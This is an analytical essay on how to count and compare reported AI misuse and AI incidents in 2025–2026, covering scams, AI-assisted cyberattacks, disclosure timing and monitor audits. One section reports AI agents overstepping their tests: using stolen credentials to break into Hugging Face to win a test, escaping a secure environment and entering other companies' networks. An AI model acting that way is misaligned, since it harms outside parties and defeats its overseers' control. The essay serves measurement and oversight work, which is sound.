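Ordinary misuse at the time was less ambitious. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024, and that these networks mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. Google reported in November that some malicious software had begun to query language models while running, but several of Google's examples were still experimental.

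By 2026 the range of reported misuse was wider. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic released on 10 September about people who had bypassed the company's safeguards for cyberattacks, misinformation, mass surveillance and work on weapons, including biological ones. Such a list shows the variety of misuse but not how common each kind is.

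Atherton's list has 148 entries from May to July 2026. Fraud was the largest group, with 27, followed by political influence, with 25. Only 11 involved agents, cybersecurity or similar operational misuse. Products from OpenAI and Google appear in quite ordinary schemes. Accounts linked to China reportedly used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy, and Google alleged that a criminal group had used Gemini to build fake websites for text-message scams.

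Losses from the scams varied widely. A resident of Indore in India lost about $2,000 to a caller using a clone of a relative's voice, a woman in Ontario lost $14,000 to a fake celebrity promotion, and an older person in the same province lost nearly $1 million to a fake video of Canada's prime minister. Even the smallest of these losses was probably larger than a typical one, because few newspapers would report a theft of $50.

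Whether cases like the espionage campaign became common in 2026 depends on how closely a case must resemble it to count. CrowdStrike's figures for the second half of the year show that intrusions in which AI agents do much of the hands-on work became more common. The OECD's entries for December 1 and 2 include a breach of Canadian government networks that exposed 125,000 documents, and an attack on an internet provider in which intruders used an AI tool to break into servers within minutes.

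However, "AI-assisted" covers anything from an attacker who asks a chatbot to fix a program to one who leaves an agent to work overnight, and news reports rarely say how much of the work the AI did. There is no public count of 2026 campaigns that matched the 2025 case in both automation and number of targets. The general method probably spread within a year, but campaigns like the 2025 case probably remained less common than the term "AI-assisted" suggests.

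Company reports may become a worse guide to trends in misuse as open-weight models improve. Anthropic can close the account of someone who attacks a bank with Claude, but no company can see what people do with a model on their own computers. If criminals switch to open-weight models, companies will catch fewer of them even if attacks increase. Victims' records would still show the attacks, though perhaps not which model the attackers used.

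### Models that left their tests

The most alarming incidents reported in 2026 happened during tests. In July, OpenAI agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Parekh, they did so to win a cybersecurity test. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers had all disclosed cases in which models that were supposed to solve a set problem went outside the test and broke into other companies' networks.

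These cases show that some models can get into real systems without anyone telling them to attack. They also show that the test environment is part of the risk, because the companies had believed their tests were separate from the outside world.

The reported incidents can't be converted into a rate, because the companies have not said how many similar tests they ran. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had documented 19 actions by two models, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, during tests in July. If those actions came from 19 separate runs out of 1,000, then 1.9% of runs went wrong. If they came from two runs out of 100,000, the figure is 0.002%. A failure rate of 1.9% would make a model unusable for many jobs, while 0.002% might be tolerable for some.

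More testing also makes a first case more likely. Developers have been giving agents longer tasks and running more of them at once, so the first break-ins could have come in 2026 even if the risk per run had not changed.

Even a known rate would apply only to those tests. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards to see what the models could do. The models also had instructions to hack something, but not the systems they entered. Security experts blamed mistakes people made in setting up the tests. A customer who asks a model with its safeguards in place to summarise a contract faces a different and presumably much smaller risk.

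The order in which these events became public is also misleading, as the table shows.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents flood a UN data site with requests | April to June | 26 September |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | 18 September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | July |
| AISI's tests of two models | July | 4 August |
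| OpenAI agent escapes a secure test environment | 20 September | 26 September |

A chart by date of disclosure would show a surge in September, but two of the three September disclosures concern events from the spring. After the Hugging Face breach, companies went back through their records and found incidents that nobody had noticed at the time. In late September, OpenAI still considered that breach its most severe incident. The number of known cases had grown a great deal since July while the worst case had stayed the same, as one would expect if much of the growth came from companies searching their records.

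Earlier models lacked the skill to break into a well-run company, so the number of successful break-ins must have risen from close to zero at some point. The public record shows that this had happened by the spring of 2026, but it can't show whether the risk per run rose or fell during the summer.

### What would make the counts comparable

Counts of use would help most, because incidents could then be expressed as a rate. Agent sessions are the simplest unit, but an agent that works for ten hours has more chances to go wrong than one that works for ten minutes. Hours of agent work would be better, with separate figures for agents that can spend money or delete files. The companies already hold this information for billing. It is commercially sensitive, but they could publish incident rates without revealing total use.

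Tracking severity over time requires a fixed threshold, like the one terabit per second above which Cloudflare counts attacks. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has a severity scale, and its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead grades events on how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. Either scale would work if people applied it the same way each year.

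A high threshold leaves few cases to count. Only 30 of the Observatory's first 698 incidents scored 7 or higher, about six a month. A rise from six to 12 in one month could easily be due to chance, so the Observatory would have to wait longer to confirm a trend in serious cases than in minor ones.

Random audits address the problem of detection. The LessWrong post *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes that developers search their records for scheming and work out what fraction of all sessions contain it. A developer could run a monitor on every session, then audit a random sample of the sessions it passed.

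Suppose the monitor flags 1,000 out of a million sessions, and reviewers confirm that 200 of the flagged sessions are incidents. The reviewers then read 10,000 of the unflagged sessions and find two more. That implies about 200 missed incidents among the 999,000 unflagged sessions, so the monitor catches roughly half. Because the reviewers found only two, the number of missed incidents could be anywhere from about 25 to 700, but the developer would still have an estimate of how much its monitor misses, which no public database can provide. If a better monitor later raised the count, the developer could repeat the audit to check whether the number of missed incidents had fallen by a similar amount.

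The rules also need to stay the same, or change in a way that analysts can correct for. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and is reclassifying its older entries by the new method, which should remove the break in the series. Replacing one language model with another can also create a break, since the two may judge borderline cases differently. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers on reports from the AI Incident Database. Analysts who use a model could keep a set of old reports and check that each new model labels them the same way.

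New reporting rules are likely to cause the next jump in recorded incidents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and CrowdStrike, support a plan under which members would have to disclose certain failures by AI agents and keep detailed records of them. The Observatory also wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. If either plan succeeds, the first year's count will probably be the highest ever. Analysts could run the old and new systems side by side for a year to see how much of the rise came from the rules. If the old system recorded 100 incidents and the new one 250, they could multiply earlier counts by 2.5 for a rough comparison.
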